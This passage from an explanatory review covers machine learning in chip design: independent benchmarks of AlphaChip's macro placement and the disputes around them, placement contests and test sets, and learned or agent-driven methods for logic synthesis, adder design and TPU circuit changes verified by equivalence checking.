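| Design | Annealing, wires | Commercial, wires | Human, wires | Annealing, slack | Commercial, slack | Human, slack |
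|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.24 | 3.76 | 0.90 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.25 | 0.36 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
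| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven cases and had the best proxy cost of all the methods in six. AlphaChip had a better proxy cost than annealing in the three MemPool cases. MemPool is the largest design, and annealing ran on it for under 12 hours, while AlphaChip ran for about 90 hours or more. Annealing might have matched AlphaChip with more time, but nobody has tested this.

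The two methods are closer on timing. Cheng and colleagues write that fine-tuned AlphaChip beat annealing on total slack in six of the nine cases, although their figures show five. Either count doesn't fit easily with their overall conclusion that annealing is superior. Neither method optimizes timing directly, since the proxy cost doesn't measure it, and the results vary a lot from run to run. In the 7 nm Ariane case, AlphaChip's total slack was 105 nanoseconds and annealing's was 141. When the researchers ran annealing with ten different random starting numbers, the total ranged from 37 to 141, with an average of 94. The main comparison happened to use the worst of the ten, so AlphaChip's win in that case may be luck. The other close results could also be luck, in either direction.

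Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of nine cases and came within 2% of annealing in the ninth. It also had less total slack than AlphaChip in six. The test may favour it slightly, because the tool that built each netlist used the Cadence placer's macro positions, and every other method then received that netlist. Goldie and colleagues object to any comparison with proprietary software released years after their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried three versions of the placer on the 7 nm Ariane, the oldest from the 2019 series. All three produced wires at least 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, so the lead does not depend on recent improvements.

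The human layouts had less total slack than AlphaChip's in all nine cases and shorter wires in seven. Designers from IBM, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego made each layout in under 12 hours. That is much less than the weeks or months Google reported for manual work, though these designers did not have to prepare a commercial chip for manufacturing.

AlphaChip used far more computing than the other methods. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, counting a GPU as ten CPUs, it used about 21,500 CPU-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the Cadence placer. Roughly half of AlphaChip's total comes from extra iterations the researchers added in response to criticism, but even without them it would have used about 12 times as much as annealing. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the run would cost about $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing. A company about to spend millions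 on manufacturing could easily afford either. Engineers who revise a design many times probably care more about the waiting time, which was 64 hours for AlphaChip, 11 hours for annealing and 20 minutes for the Cadence placer.

The new results support Google's researchers on the point that pre-training helps. In the five BlackParrot and MemPool cases where training from scratch also worked, starting from Google's checkpoint shortened the final wires by 6% to 31%. In the sixth, the 7 nm MemPool, only the run from the checkpoint converged. The 2023 assessment had therefore understated what AlphaChip could do on larger designs, but the improvement was too small to change the overall ranking.

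The 2023 assessment had found that the rough placement Google used in clustering reduced wirelength by up to 10%. But with the newer code and the 7 nm Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that wires were about 5% shorter without the placement information.

They also tested larger blocks by joining copies of Google's public Ariane design. With four copies, or 532 macros, training from scratch failed. Fine-tuning the checkpoint worked but took 189 hours. Annealing took ten hours and found a slightly better proxy cost, with 12% shorter estimated wires. Google has said it uses AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. The enlarged Ariane is an artificial case made of repeated parts with identical macros, and the public data are too incomplete for a post-route comparison.

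### What nobody outside Google has tested

The biggest gap in the independent tests is pre-training on a large private collection of designs. Google trained its checkpoint on TPU blocks, and the San Diego tests applied it to quite different processors. A large chip company would train AlphaChip on its own earlier blocks, which may closely resemble the next ones. Markov, one of the method's harshest critics, suggests this could explain why Google finds it useful, because engineers revise the same block many times and a policy trained on earlier versions could have an advantage.

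Cheng and colleagues could imitate Google's pre-training only on a small scale. They made seven altered copies of Ariane by flipping the design and shifting its outside connections, pre-trained on those, and then fine-tuned on the original. This took about as long as training from scratch and produced a worse proxy cost than Google's checkpoint. Pre-training on the 45 nm MemPool worked with three or four altered copies but failed with five or seven. Altered copies of one block are a poor substitute for several generations of real chips, so these failures are weak evidence of what Google can do with its own data.

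The updated assessment also leaves out a newer option in Google's program that places the standard cells with DREAMPlace, a fast analytical method. Goldie and colleagues now recommend this option, but Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to test the method published in *Nature*. Their results therefore apply to the 2021 method with a newer checkpoint, and today's best version of AlphaChip may perform better.

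Google could fill most of these gaps by running its current system on the same public designs. *Updates Spark Uproar*, a late 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, reports that the magazine asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results, but they provided none. Neither Google nor the original researchers appear to have replied publicly to the updated assessment. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction in any journal or conference. On the public evidence, AlphaChip works as a placement method, but it is slow and usually does worse than the best alternatives. This is compatible with good results on TPU blocks, where it has had far more relevant training, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper's broader suggestion that the method had surpassed the best existing ones.

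### Markov's critique and the reply

Markov goes further than the San Diego group. He argues that *Stronger Baselines* and the 2023 assessment confirm each other and together show that the *Nature* paper is unreliable. Part of his case is that AlphaChip places macros one at a time and cannot revise an earlier choice within a layout, while annealing can revise any position at any point. He also says that the *Nature* paper handicapped RePlAce by giving it clusters of cells, when its designers meant it for millions of individual cells. Goldie and colleagues reply that they consulted Kahng, one of RePlAce's developers, about its settings before they published.

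Markov also accuses the *Nature* researchers of selective reporting and of probable data contamination, which would mean that the training blocks included the test blocks or closely related ones. Google has not released either set, so outsiders cannot rule out contamination, but Markov has no direct evidence of it. Goldie and colleagues deny all the accusations.

They also say that Markov presented *Stronger Baselines* as separate evidence without disclosing that he co-wrote it, and that his article left out his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. An earlier version, *The False Dawn* (2023), did mention the job and disclosed that Kahng had supervised his doctorate in the 1990s. These ties weaken his argument that independent groups reached the same conclusion. The San Diego group also built its annealing program from the description in *Stronger Baselines*, which weakens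 the argument further. The ties matter much less for the San Diego measurements, because the data and scripts are public and Cheng and colleagues report that other people have reproduced their annealing results.

The later San Diego tests found that pre-training clearly improved results on the larger designs, which casts doubt on Markov's claim that it did not help in the setting the *Nature* paper described.

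### The lawsuit and the journals' decisions

Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the researchers behind *Stronger Baselines*, in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower laws. As Communications of the ACM reported, his amended complaint of February 2023 alleged that flaws in the *Nature* study had biased the comparison towards reinforcement learning, and that a fair test gave "decidedly mixed" results. He also alleged fraud and scientific misconduct, and claimed that people who reported to Jeff Dean, a senior co-author of the *Nature* paper, had led the committee that rejected his manuscript.

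The paper's lead researchers have always denied fraud. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. In 2023 the court refused Google's request to throw out the case, which means only that the claims, if true, could justify a lawsuit. The two sides settled in May 2024, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

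Kahng, a professor in San Diego, confirms in *For the Record* (2023) that he reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* before publication. He also wrote the admiring News and Views article that introduced the paper to the journal's readers. He retracted the article in September 2023 because, according to the retraction notice, new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

*Nature* added its editor's note to the paper in the same week and removed it a year later without a public explanation. Goldie and colleagues quote a private message from April 2024 in which a senior editor at the journal told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* evidently decided that the paper could stand, but that decision does not establish whether AlphaChip beats stronger baselines, which has to be tested experimentally.

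Markov's article has also come under investigation. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean complained about it in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, whose editor-in-chief, James Larus, invited them in December 2024 to submit their technical response for peer review. The magazine's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), later attached an expression of concern to the article. The notice means that an inquiry is under way, not that the ACM has found a fault. The inquiry covers the article's content and "transparency of disclosure". The notice was still in place in 2026, and the ACM does not appear to have announced an outcome.

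## What public benchmarks and contests show about placement methods

Many other placement methods have appeared since AlphaChip. Their developers usually compare them on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of designs that anyone can download. These comparisons can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the designs, the rival methods and the stage at which researchers measure the result.

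### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of placement methods should give every method the same designs, with the same chip outline and external connections. The designs should suit a recent manufacturing process. The baselines should include the best existing tools, which may be a commercial placer or a well-tuned annealing program rather than a recent neural network. Every method should get similar computing power and time.

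One run per method is not enough to compare placement methods, because many of them make random choices. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm version of the Ariane processor. The proxy costs ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, but total negative slack after routing ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of the runs used the same random seed and still ended at 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. With this much variation, a researcher who ran two equally good methods once each could easily report that one had halved the total negative slack.

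The measurements should also come from a fully routed layout, but most of the research lacks such measurements. Cheng and colleagues cite eleven later papers on reinforcement learning for macro placement that tested only old contest designs and reported no post-route results.

### The main test sets

The International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) and the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD) supplied most of the older test sets, many through contests. Research groups built the newer ones to follow a layout through to the end of the design flow.

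| Test set | Designs | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCAD 2004 | 17 IBM circuits, with a few hundred macros each | Proxy cost | Very old technology |
| ISPD 2005 | 8 | Estimated wirelength | Old designs, seldom routed |
| ICCAD 2015 | 8 | Wirelength, congestion and timing | Results often come from rough routing |
| UC San Diego | 3 processors in three processes, with 133 to 324 macros | Post-route results | Few designs; needs commercial tools |
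| ChiPBench | 20 | Post-route results | About half have no macros |
| PlaceReasoner-Bench | 8, each in two shapes | Post-route results | 45 nm process |

The San Diego processors range from about 100,000 to 2.7 million standard cells, and components fill 68% of the available area, as in Google's public version of Ariane. In *PlaceReasoner-Beta*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that components fill only around 30% of the area in ChiPBench's layouts, compared with 60% to 70% in practice. That much spare room makes it easy to avoid congestion, which is one of the main things a placement test should measure. Their own set, PlaceReasoner-Bench, has more realistic blocks and runs on free tools, including the open-source layout software OpenROAD, but its 45 nm process is far from the state of the art.

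Machine learning papers still usually use ISPD 2005, which makes it easy to compare a new method with a dozen earlier ones. But researchers have been tuning programs to the same eight designs for two decades, so some of the progress may not carry over to other chips.

### Licences and commercial tools

The strongest baselines are often commercial tools, whose licences have traditionally restricted what users may publish about them. Cheng and colleagues needed permission from Cadence, one of the largest design software companies, to release the scripts that ran its tools. They credit vendors' policy changes since late 2022 for making the release possible. Anyone with a licence for the same tool versions can now repeat their tests.

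The San Diego study compares Cadence's macro placer with research programs but not with a rival vendor's product, and the researchers state in a footnote that they did not benchmark the design tools they used. Because the foundry's technical data are confidential, Cheng and colleagues give the 12 nm wirelength and power results only relative to AlphaChip's and do not disclose the target clock speed. A chip company choosing between two commercial placers will therefore find little help in public research and has to run its own trial.

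### A misleading proxy

In one of the San Diego results, the placement with the lower proxy cost was the worse one. The table compares fine-tuned AlphaChip with Cadence's placer on the 45 nm version of MemPool Group. Lower is better for every measure, and slack is the amount by which signals are late.

| Measure | AlphaChip | Commercial placer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength (scaled) | 0.062 | 0.057 |
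| Density | 1.006 | 1.495 |
| Congestion | 1.086 | 1.554 |
| **Proxy cost** | **1.108** | **1.581** |
| Wire after routing (m) | 112.5 | 102.9 |
| Worst slack (ps) | 51 | 20 |
| Total slack (ns) | 32.1 | 1.0 |
| Power (W) | 2.68 | 2.59 |

In this study, the proxy cost is the wirelength plus half the density and half the congestion. AlphaChip's layout has a proxy cost of 0.062 + 0.503 + 0.543 = 1.108, which is 30% better than the commercial layout's. After routing, however, the commercial layout had about 9% less wire, used less power and had almost no late signals.

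The proxy's wirelength estimate correctly identified the layout with shorter wires, but it makes up only about 5% of the total. The density and congestion estimates outweighed it, and both were unreliable here. Cheng and colleagues calculated them for the commercial layout by keeping its macro positions and using Google's program to place rough clusters of standard cells around them. A density above 1 means that components overlap, which is not allowed in the finished layout. The commercial tool later placed the millions of individual cells properly, and both layouts went through routing without breaking any manufacturing rules.

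MemPool Group is an extreme case, but the proxy is also weak at ranking good layouts of the same design. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1, and calculated the Kendall rank correlation between the proxy cost and each final measure. This correlation is the share of layout pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives about 0. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power, 0.09 for total slack and 0.05 for worst slack. At 0.09, the layout with the better proxy cost also has the better total slack in only about 55% of pairs. All 30 layouts were fairly good, so the proxy may still be useful for weeding out bad ones.

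ChiPBench tested other AI methods by taking their layouts through the rest of the design process. Here too, there was often a substantial mismatch between the quick estimates that the methods optimise and the final power, performance and area.

Placement researchers knew of such problems well before AlphaChip. According to *ISPD 2014 & 2015 Detailed Routing-Driven Placement Contests* (Bustany, Chinnery and colleagues, 2018), the organisers designed those contests around detailed routing partly because rough routing predicted it poorly. One recent response, *DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains a reinforcement learning program to find several different layouts with nearly the best wirelength, so that later tools can choose among them. On one ISPD 2005 design, the layout with the shortest estimated wires was often not the least congested. But congestion was also estimated,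 so it is still unclear how much the extra choice improves a finished chip.

### Learning from expert layouts

Another response is to replace the proxy with a score learned from human layouts. Engineers find it hard to specify everything that makes a layout good, such as how to avoid awkward gaps between macros, but companies have plenty of finished layouts. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 50 layouts made with a human expert's help for one design in each of two test sets.

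A finished layout does not record the order of the engineer's decisions, so the researchers assume one. They remove all the macros and put them back one at a time. At each step, they treat the expert's position as the right answer and pick another legal position at random as a worse one. A neural network then learns a score r for positions by maximising the average of

log σ(r(expert) − r(random)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

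minus a small penalty for large scores. If the expert's position scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88, meaning that the network gives an 88% chance that the expert's choice is the better one. A placement policy then trains with these scores as its reward. Unlike AlphaChip, it gets feedback after every macro.

This version nearly always recognised the expert's choice on designs like those it had trained on, but did much worse on a very different one. A second version, which learns from the expert's whole sequence of placements, did better on unfamiliar designs. Compared with MaskPlace, an earlier reinforcement learning method that mainly minimises wirelength, it reduced wirelength by 5.4% on average and excess demand for wiring space by more than 70% on the ICCAD 2015 designs. Its results for worst slack were less impressive.

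These figures come from a commercial tool's rough routing, not a finished layout. Chen and colleagues also ran six open designs through detailed routing, which is a better test. The method could work better at a large chip company, which has far more expert layouts than the researchers had, if its old layouts are good enough to copy.

### Tree search

Some newer methods can revise their earlier choices, which Markov criticised AlphaChip for being unable to do. *RollPlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from several complete layouts, made by a neural network or a simple rule, and stores them as branches of a tree. It then repeatedly picks a branch, moves some of its macros and adds the result to the tree. Sometimes it also changes the order in which it places the macros.

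The main difficulty is deciding which branch to try next. *RSPlace* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that scores each branch as Q + α/√N, where Q is the best result found in that branch so far, N is the number of visits, and α sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. A branch visited four times gets half the α/√N bonus of one visited once, so the search keeps returning to good layouts without ignoring the others.

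RSPlace also rotates macros. On one ISPD 2005 design, its estimated wirelength was 12% below that of EfficientPlace, an earlier tree-search method. But the test produced only this estimate, and many real memories cannot be rotated by 90 degrees because their connections and internal wires have a fixed direction. The organisers of a 2026 placement contest banned such rotations for this reason. Some of RSPlace's gain might therefore disappear on a real chip.

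RollPlace has better evidence, because its developers also ran 19 designs through OpenROAD and reported gains on several final measures. It soon lost its lead on ISPD 2005 to C2FPlace. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe this program in *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* and report 17.9% less estimated wirelength on average. C2FPlace keeps a population of layouts, repositions random groups of macros and discards the worst results. It then makes adjustments too fine for the grid that earlier methods use.

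The researchers took their rivals' figures from earlier papers instead of running every method on the same computers, which is a common weakness in these comparisons. The RSPlace and C2FPlace papers both give AlphaChip's wirelength on the design adaptec2 as 351.71, with a standard deviation of 38.20, so the number almost certainly comes from a single old set of runs. That wirelength is about three times the figure for simulated annealing, a far larger gap than the San Diego group found on its own designs, so beating it is weak evidence for a new method.

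### Language-model reasoning

PlaceReasoner-Beta, by Li, Wang and colleagues, imitates the way an engineer works. A vision-language model takes a picture of the empty chip, a list of macros and a description of their connections as input, and proposes positions and orientations for the macros. One checker looks for overlaps and poor arrangements, such as channels too narrow for wires, and another runs the first steps of layout and reports problems. The system then fully routes the most promising candidates and uses the results to improve them.

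The tests cover the 16 tasks in PlaceReasoner-Bench. After routing, PlaceReasoner-Beta had 61% less total negative slack than the classical methods on square chips and 53% less on chips twice as long as they were wide. It was the only method that routed all eight long chips with no more than two violations of the manufacturing rules. It also produced shorter wires on most designs, although it did not optimise wirelength directly.

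This is the most relevant evidence of the three, since it uses final measurements and anyone can rerun the tests with free tools. But the same researchers designed the method and the benchmark, and PlaceReasoner-Beta uses post-route results as feedback while it works, whereas conventional placers usually produce one layout. A fairer test would route as many candidates from each conventional placer as from PlaceReasoner-Beta and keep the best. This would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning and how much from repeated feedback.

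Conventional methods have also improved. *Re2MaP* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines analytical placement with evolutionary search and uses no trained model. Across seven open designs, it reduced total negative slack after full layout by an average of 34% compared with Hier-RTLMP, a leading academic placer. It also had the best average rank for timing and power against seven other placers, two of which use reinforcement learning. These results suggest that a new AI method has to beat recent conventional programs, since beating the 2021 version of AlphaChip is only weak evidence of progress.

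### A contest with equal computing

Contests can fix some of these problems because the organisers run every program themselves. Partcl, a chip software start-up, and the trading firm Hudson River Trading organised the largest recent contest for macro placement, the *Macro Place Challenge 2026*, with a grand prize of $20,000. Entrants could use any method, and every program had one hour per design on the same kind of computer. The first round ranked programs by their average proxy cost on the 17 IBM circuits.

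Independent checking mattered, as one team reported a score of 1.36 but the judges measured 1.54. On an early leaderboard, 73 of the 118 entries beat RePlAce's score of 1.458, though many scores were still unverified. RePlAce had a better proxy cost than simulated annealing on all 17 circuits, but annealing has the better proxy cost in all nine cases on the San Diego processors. The versions and settings may differ, but the reversal suggests that methods shouldn't be ranked on one family of designs.

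Team Archgen won the first round with a score of 0.951, according to naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. Its program searches for layouts without a trained neural network. It generates varied starting layouts, quickly scores them and spends most of the hour making small repairs to the best ones. In one part of the work, it tried 11.7 million moves and kept about 2%. The team noticed that wirelength had become a tiny part of the score, so it focused mostly on congestion and density.

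That was sensible for the first round, but the same terms gave misleading scores on MemPool Group. The grand prize was meant to correct for this by running the top seven entries through OpenROAD on 45 nm designs, some of them hidden from the teams, and judging timing and area. Archgen's account includes no post-route result. Under these rules, a program whose layouts route well despite a poor proxy cost, like Cadence's on MemPool Group, might never reach the second round.

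Recent ISPD contests have covered steps other than placement. The 2025 contest was about routing and drew 12 final entries from 46 registrations. The winner had the best average rank after each team's worst result was dropped, though it did not come first on any of the six designs. Entrants in the 2026 contest resized gates and added buffers after placement (Kahng et al., 2026).

### What public designs leave out

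A good benchmark can show whether one program beats another on a given design with a given amount of computing. It can also disprove a claim that a method is best in general. It is less useful for predicting how much a company would gain on its next chip.

Some commercial blocks have more macros than any of the San Diego processors. Private designs also have requirements that public tests mostly leave out. Shi and colleagues list several, including keeping related macros together, lining them up with the flow of data and leaving certain regions empty. These requirements differ from project to project, and the researchers cite them as a main reason human experts still largely decide the final macro layout in industry.

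Benchmarks also hold constant some things that engineers can change. When no good placement exists, a design team may enlarge a block, move its outside connections or ask for different RTL code. Public tests don't measure any advantage from training on earlier versions of the same block. Chip companies could measure this advantage by running the open programs on several generations of their own blocks, but others could learn from the results only if the companies published them.

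## Experiments on logic synthesis, routing, timing and accelerator architecture

Researchers have tested programs that propose designs, or predict how they will turn out, in logic synthesis, routing and the architecture of whole accelerators, as well as in placement. A tool can then score the results, but the quality of the scores varies a lot. In logic synthesis, a tool can prove that a changed circuit still computes the same function and then add up the area of its cells. In architecture search, the score usually comes from a simulation of a chip that has not been built.

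### Circuits as graphs

A synthesis tool simplifies a circuit before choosing standard cells to build it. ABC, an open-source program that synthesis researchers commonly use, does this on an and-inverter graph. Each node is a two-input AND gate, and each link either passes a signal unchanged or inverts it. AND and inversion together can express any logic function. For example, "a OR b" is the inverse of "(NOT a) AND (NOT b)", so it takes one node. The number of nodes is a rough guide to the circuit's area, and the number on the longest path, called the depth, is a rough guide to its delay.

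ABC shrinks the graph with a series of transformations called a recipe. *OpenABC-D* (Chowdhury, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes seven transformations. Balancing regroups gates to reduce depth. For example, "a AND b AND c AND d" has depth 3 as a chain but depth 2 as a tree. Rewriting replaces small pieces of the graph with smaller equivalents, such as replacing the three-node "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" with the two-node "a AND (b OR c)". Refactoring does the same for larger pieces, and resubstitution rebuilds a node's function from other existing nodes. Rewriting, refactoring and resubstitution each have a second version that also allows changes that don't immediately shrink the graph, because they may make it possible to shrink it later.

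With seven possible transformations at each of twenty steps, there are 7^20 recipes (about 8 × 10^16). The choice matters because each transformation changes the graph that the next one works on. In an example from *DAG-aware Synthesis Orchestration* (2023), rewriting or refactoring cuts a 25-node graph to 23 nodes, while resubstitution cuts it to 22. *FlowTune* (2022), which describes a program for choosing recipes, analysed 100 random recipes and found that the earliest steps had the most effect, since they determine what is left for later steps to improve.

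### Does a recipe need to fit the circuit?

Engineers usually rely on logic synthesis recipes that work reasonably well on most designs, or adjust them by trial and error. A learned search could do better if different circuits need different recipes. Chowdhury and colleagues tested 1,500 random recipes on 29 open designs, which took more than 200,000 hours of computing. Less than 30% of the best recipes were the same across different designs.

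*Rethinking Reinforcement Learning based Logic Synthesis* (2022) examined policies trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each transformation that improves the graph. It found that these policies chose their steps without regard to the circuit's current state, and that the order of the steps made fairly little difference. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to find one common recipe of ten steps. The recipe also worked well on an industrial circuit with about 3.47 million nodes, far larger than the training circuits.

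Both findings can be true, because one good recipe may come close to the best result on many circuits even if the best recipe differs from circuit to circuit. A learned policy could then improve on that recipe only slightly. *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization* (2026), a survey, still describes weak generalisation across circuits and tools and a need for frequent retraining.

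Some of the choices in these searches are also redundant. Zhu (2026), in *Rethinking Logic Optimization Operators*, had language-model agents read the source code of ABC and a related program to find operations that were equivalent or had no effect. This reduced one collection of 40 ready-made scripts to 31, partly because several scripts differed only in a step whose result the program discarded. Zhu also added two rules to ABC that skip unnecessary work, which cut the running time of one command by 11% on 66 circuits and left the output bit-for-bit identical. The gain is small, but the rules require no trained model and cannot make the circuit worse.

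### PrefixRL's adders

Reinforcement learning has had clearer success with a narrower task, designing adders. In *PrefixRL*, an NVIDIA project, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a program to arrange the logic that computes the carries when a circuit adds two numbers.

In an adder, the carry into each position depends on all the lower positions. The circuit can combine the carry information for neighbouring groups of bits, and the grouping does not affect the answer, just as (2 + 3) + 4 equals 2 + (3 + 4). With four inputs, a simple chain needs three combining units and has depth 3. Adding a fourth unit lets the circuit handle the upper and lower pairs at the same time, which reduces the depth to 2. A 32-bit adder has 465 places where a designer could add an extra unit, so there are up to 2^465 arrangements, about 10^140.

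PrefixRL starts with a standard adder and adds or removes one unit at a time. After each change, it repairs the arrangement so that the circuit still adds correctly. A synthesis tool then builds the circuit from standard cells, and the reward is the reduction in area and delay. A neural network learns to estimate the long-term value of each change:

value of a change = reward now + 0.75 × value of the best next change

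Suppose a change makes the adder worse by 1 unit but allows a second change that improves it by 4. The first change has a value of −1 + 0.75 × 4 = 2, so the program should make it.

At equal delay, PrefixRL's 32-bit adders were up to 16.0% smaller than the best earlier ones, and its 64-bit adders were up to 30.2% smaller. The largest savings came at very tight delay targets, and over much of the range the 32-bit adders were only 2% to 8% smaller. Roy and colleagues trained the program with free tools and a 45 nm cell library, then ran seven of its adders through a commercial tool with an 8 nm library. The adders were smaller and faster than the commercial tool's own, except at the tightest delay target. This is good evidence that what the program learned was not specific to one tool.

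Another of their experiments shows why the score has to come from a real synthesis tool. The researchers trained some agents with a simple formula, in which each unit has an area of 1 and a delay of 1 plus half the number of units it feeds. The agents' 32-bit adders scored better on this formula than the best published ones. But after synthesis, some older designs with worse scores were smaller and faster than the agents' adders, because the synthesis tool could improve the older designs more.

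Scoring adders by synthesizing them takes a lot of compute. Evaluating one 64-bit adder took about 36 seconds, and training took about five days with 192 synthesis processes running in parallel. The results cover only adders whose inputs all arrive at the same time, and they leave out power. An adder is a small part of a chip, so making it 30% smaller shrinks the chip only slightly.

### How equivalence checking works

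Every circuit PrefixRL can build adds correctly, but a program that rewrites arbitrary logic might change what the circuit computes. Engineers can catch such mistakes with formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input.

The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. A logic solver then determines whether any input could make one of these gates output 1. If the solver finds such an input, engineers have a concrete example of the error. If it proves that none exists, which it can do without trying every input, the circuits are equivalent. Circuits with registers are harder to compare, but if a change doesn't alter the registers, the checker can compare the logic between them piece by piece.

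Ordinary tests are much weaker than formal equivalence checking. Youngman and colleagues cite a study of hardware code written by language models in which 44.2% of the designs that passed their testbenches failed formal equivalence checking. A search can make this problem worse, because deleting necessary logic is an easy way to make a circuit smaller. Without an exact check, the program with the best score may be one that breaks the circuit in a way the tests miss.

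A pass does not rule out bugs already in the original, and it does not measure quality. The area after synthesis is an exact sum of cell areas, but the timing is an estimate.

### Agents that rewrite the synthesis program

Researchers can let language models edit the synthesis tool itself if an exact check is in place. Yu and Ren (2026) did this in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* with ABC, which by their count has more than 1.2 million lines of code in over 4,000 files.

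They first added existing human-written extensions. One agent then planned the changes and three others made them, working on the recipe chooser, the graph transformations and the mapper, which picks standard cells. After each change, the system compiled the program, ran it on benchmark circuits and checked that every output was equivalent to its input. It discarded any version that failed, ran the rest through eight synthesis flows on each circuit with an academic 7 nm library, and kept changes that improved the results.

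The score in the table is an average that closely follows area multiplied by delay. Lower is better.

| Version of ABC | Score |
|---|---|
| Stock ABC | 1.21 |
| With human-written extensions | 1.00 |
| Agents changed only the recipe chooser | 0.962 |
| Agents changed only the graph transformations | 0.957 |
| Agents changed only the mapper | 0.988 |
| Agents changed all three | 0.917 |

The human extensions reduced the score by 17%, and the agents then reduced it by another 8.3%. The improvements to the three parts combined almost as well as if they had been independent, which would have given a final score of 0.962 × 0.957 × 0.988 = 0.910, compared with the actual 0.917. Worst negative slack also improved by 8% to 9% on average.

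The language models cost about $2,400 in total, most of it for studying the existing code. Each round of changes cost $60 to $80 and took two or three hours on 87 computers. Human engineers can spend days or weeks on a single round, according to Yu and Ren. The agents were good at adjusting neglected thresholds and refining existing rules. Entirely new algorithms failed more often, usually because they crashed, did not compile or produced wrong circuits.

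The equivalence check makes it very unlikely that broken circuits account for the gain. But the reported averages come from the same benchmark suites that guided the changes, so the improvement on other circuits could be smaller.

In a later experiment, *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026), Ouyang, Luo and colleagues compared their own system with three others on 16 designs. One was Yu and Ren's version of ABC. Another was the system in *RTLScout* (2026), which combines rewriting RTL code with a search over synthesis recipes and had reduced area and delay by 10% to 40% on four blocks in its developers' tests. Ouyang and colleagues report an average area saving of 1.23%, 2.75 percentage points better than the best rival, which implies that this rival increased area by about 1.5%. The best rival on power saved only about 0.1%. The rivals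 did improve worst slack, by up to 55% on average, so they may have traded area for speed. Ouyang and colleagues may not have set up the competing systems as well as their developers would have. Even so, gains on one set of circuits evidently do not carry over automatically to another.

For each region of a circuit, Ouyang and colleagues' system decides whether to rewrite the RTL code or the synthesis algorithm. In a processor design, for example, rewriting the RTL code for a region that adds numbers reduced its depth from 65 to 45, while changing the algorithm reduced it only to 61. In a region of control logic, changing the algorithm reduced the depth from 13 to 11, and rewriting the RTL code did not help. A statistical model predicts the gain from each option using earlier attempts on similar regions, and a language model makes the final choice. Every candidate must pass an equivalence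 check before the system scores it.

The system improved worst slack by 103% on average, but this doesn't show that a typical design now meets its timing target. An improvement of 100% would bring a late signal exactly to its deadline, and a few much larger improvements could lift the average above that even if other designs are still late. For example, a design that starts 1 picosecond late and ends 4 picoseconds early counts as a 500% improvement.

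Agents can also operate a commercial synthesis tool without changing its code. *SynAct* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that reads the tool's timing reports, looks up suitable commands in the manual, tries them and keeps the best result. Across 14 designs, the average worst negative slack (how late the slowest signal arrives) fell to 27% of its starting value. However, the starting point was a basic run with an untuned recipe, which an experienced engineer would also have improved.

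### AlphaEvolve and the TPU circuit

Google has included an AI-generated change to an arithmetic circuit in the design of a TPU, its commercial accelerator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent of the same name. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the agent builds on the best versions. Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already heavily optimised, and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power use. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code to remove unnecessary bits.

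Google has not published the circuit, but a made-up example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, so the sum of four such products is at most 260,100, which fits in 18 bits. If the code sets aside 20 bits for the sum, the top two are always zero, so a designer can remove them and the logic that computes them.

The proposal had to pass what Google DeepMind calls "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly. The company did not name these methods, though formal equivalence checking is well suited to a change like this. TPU designers also checked the proposal, and Google then integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

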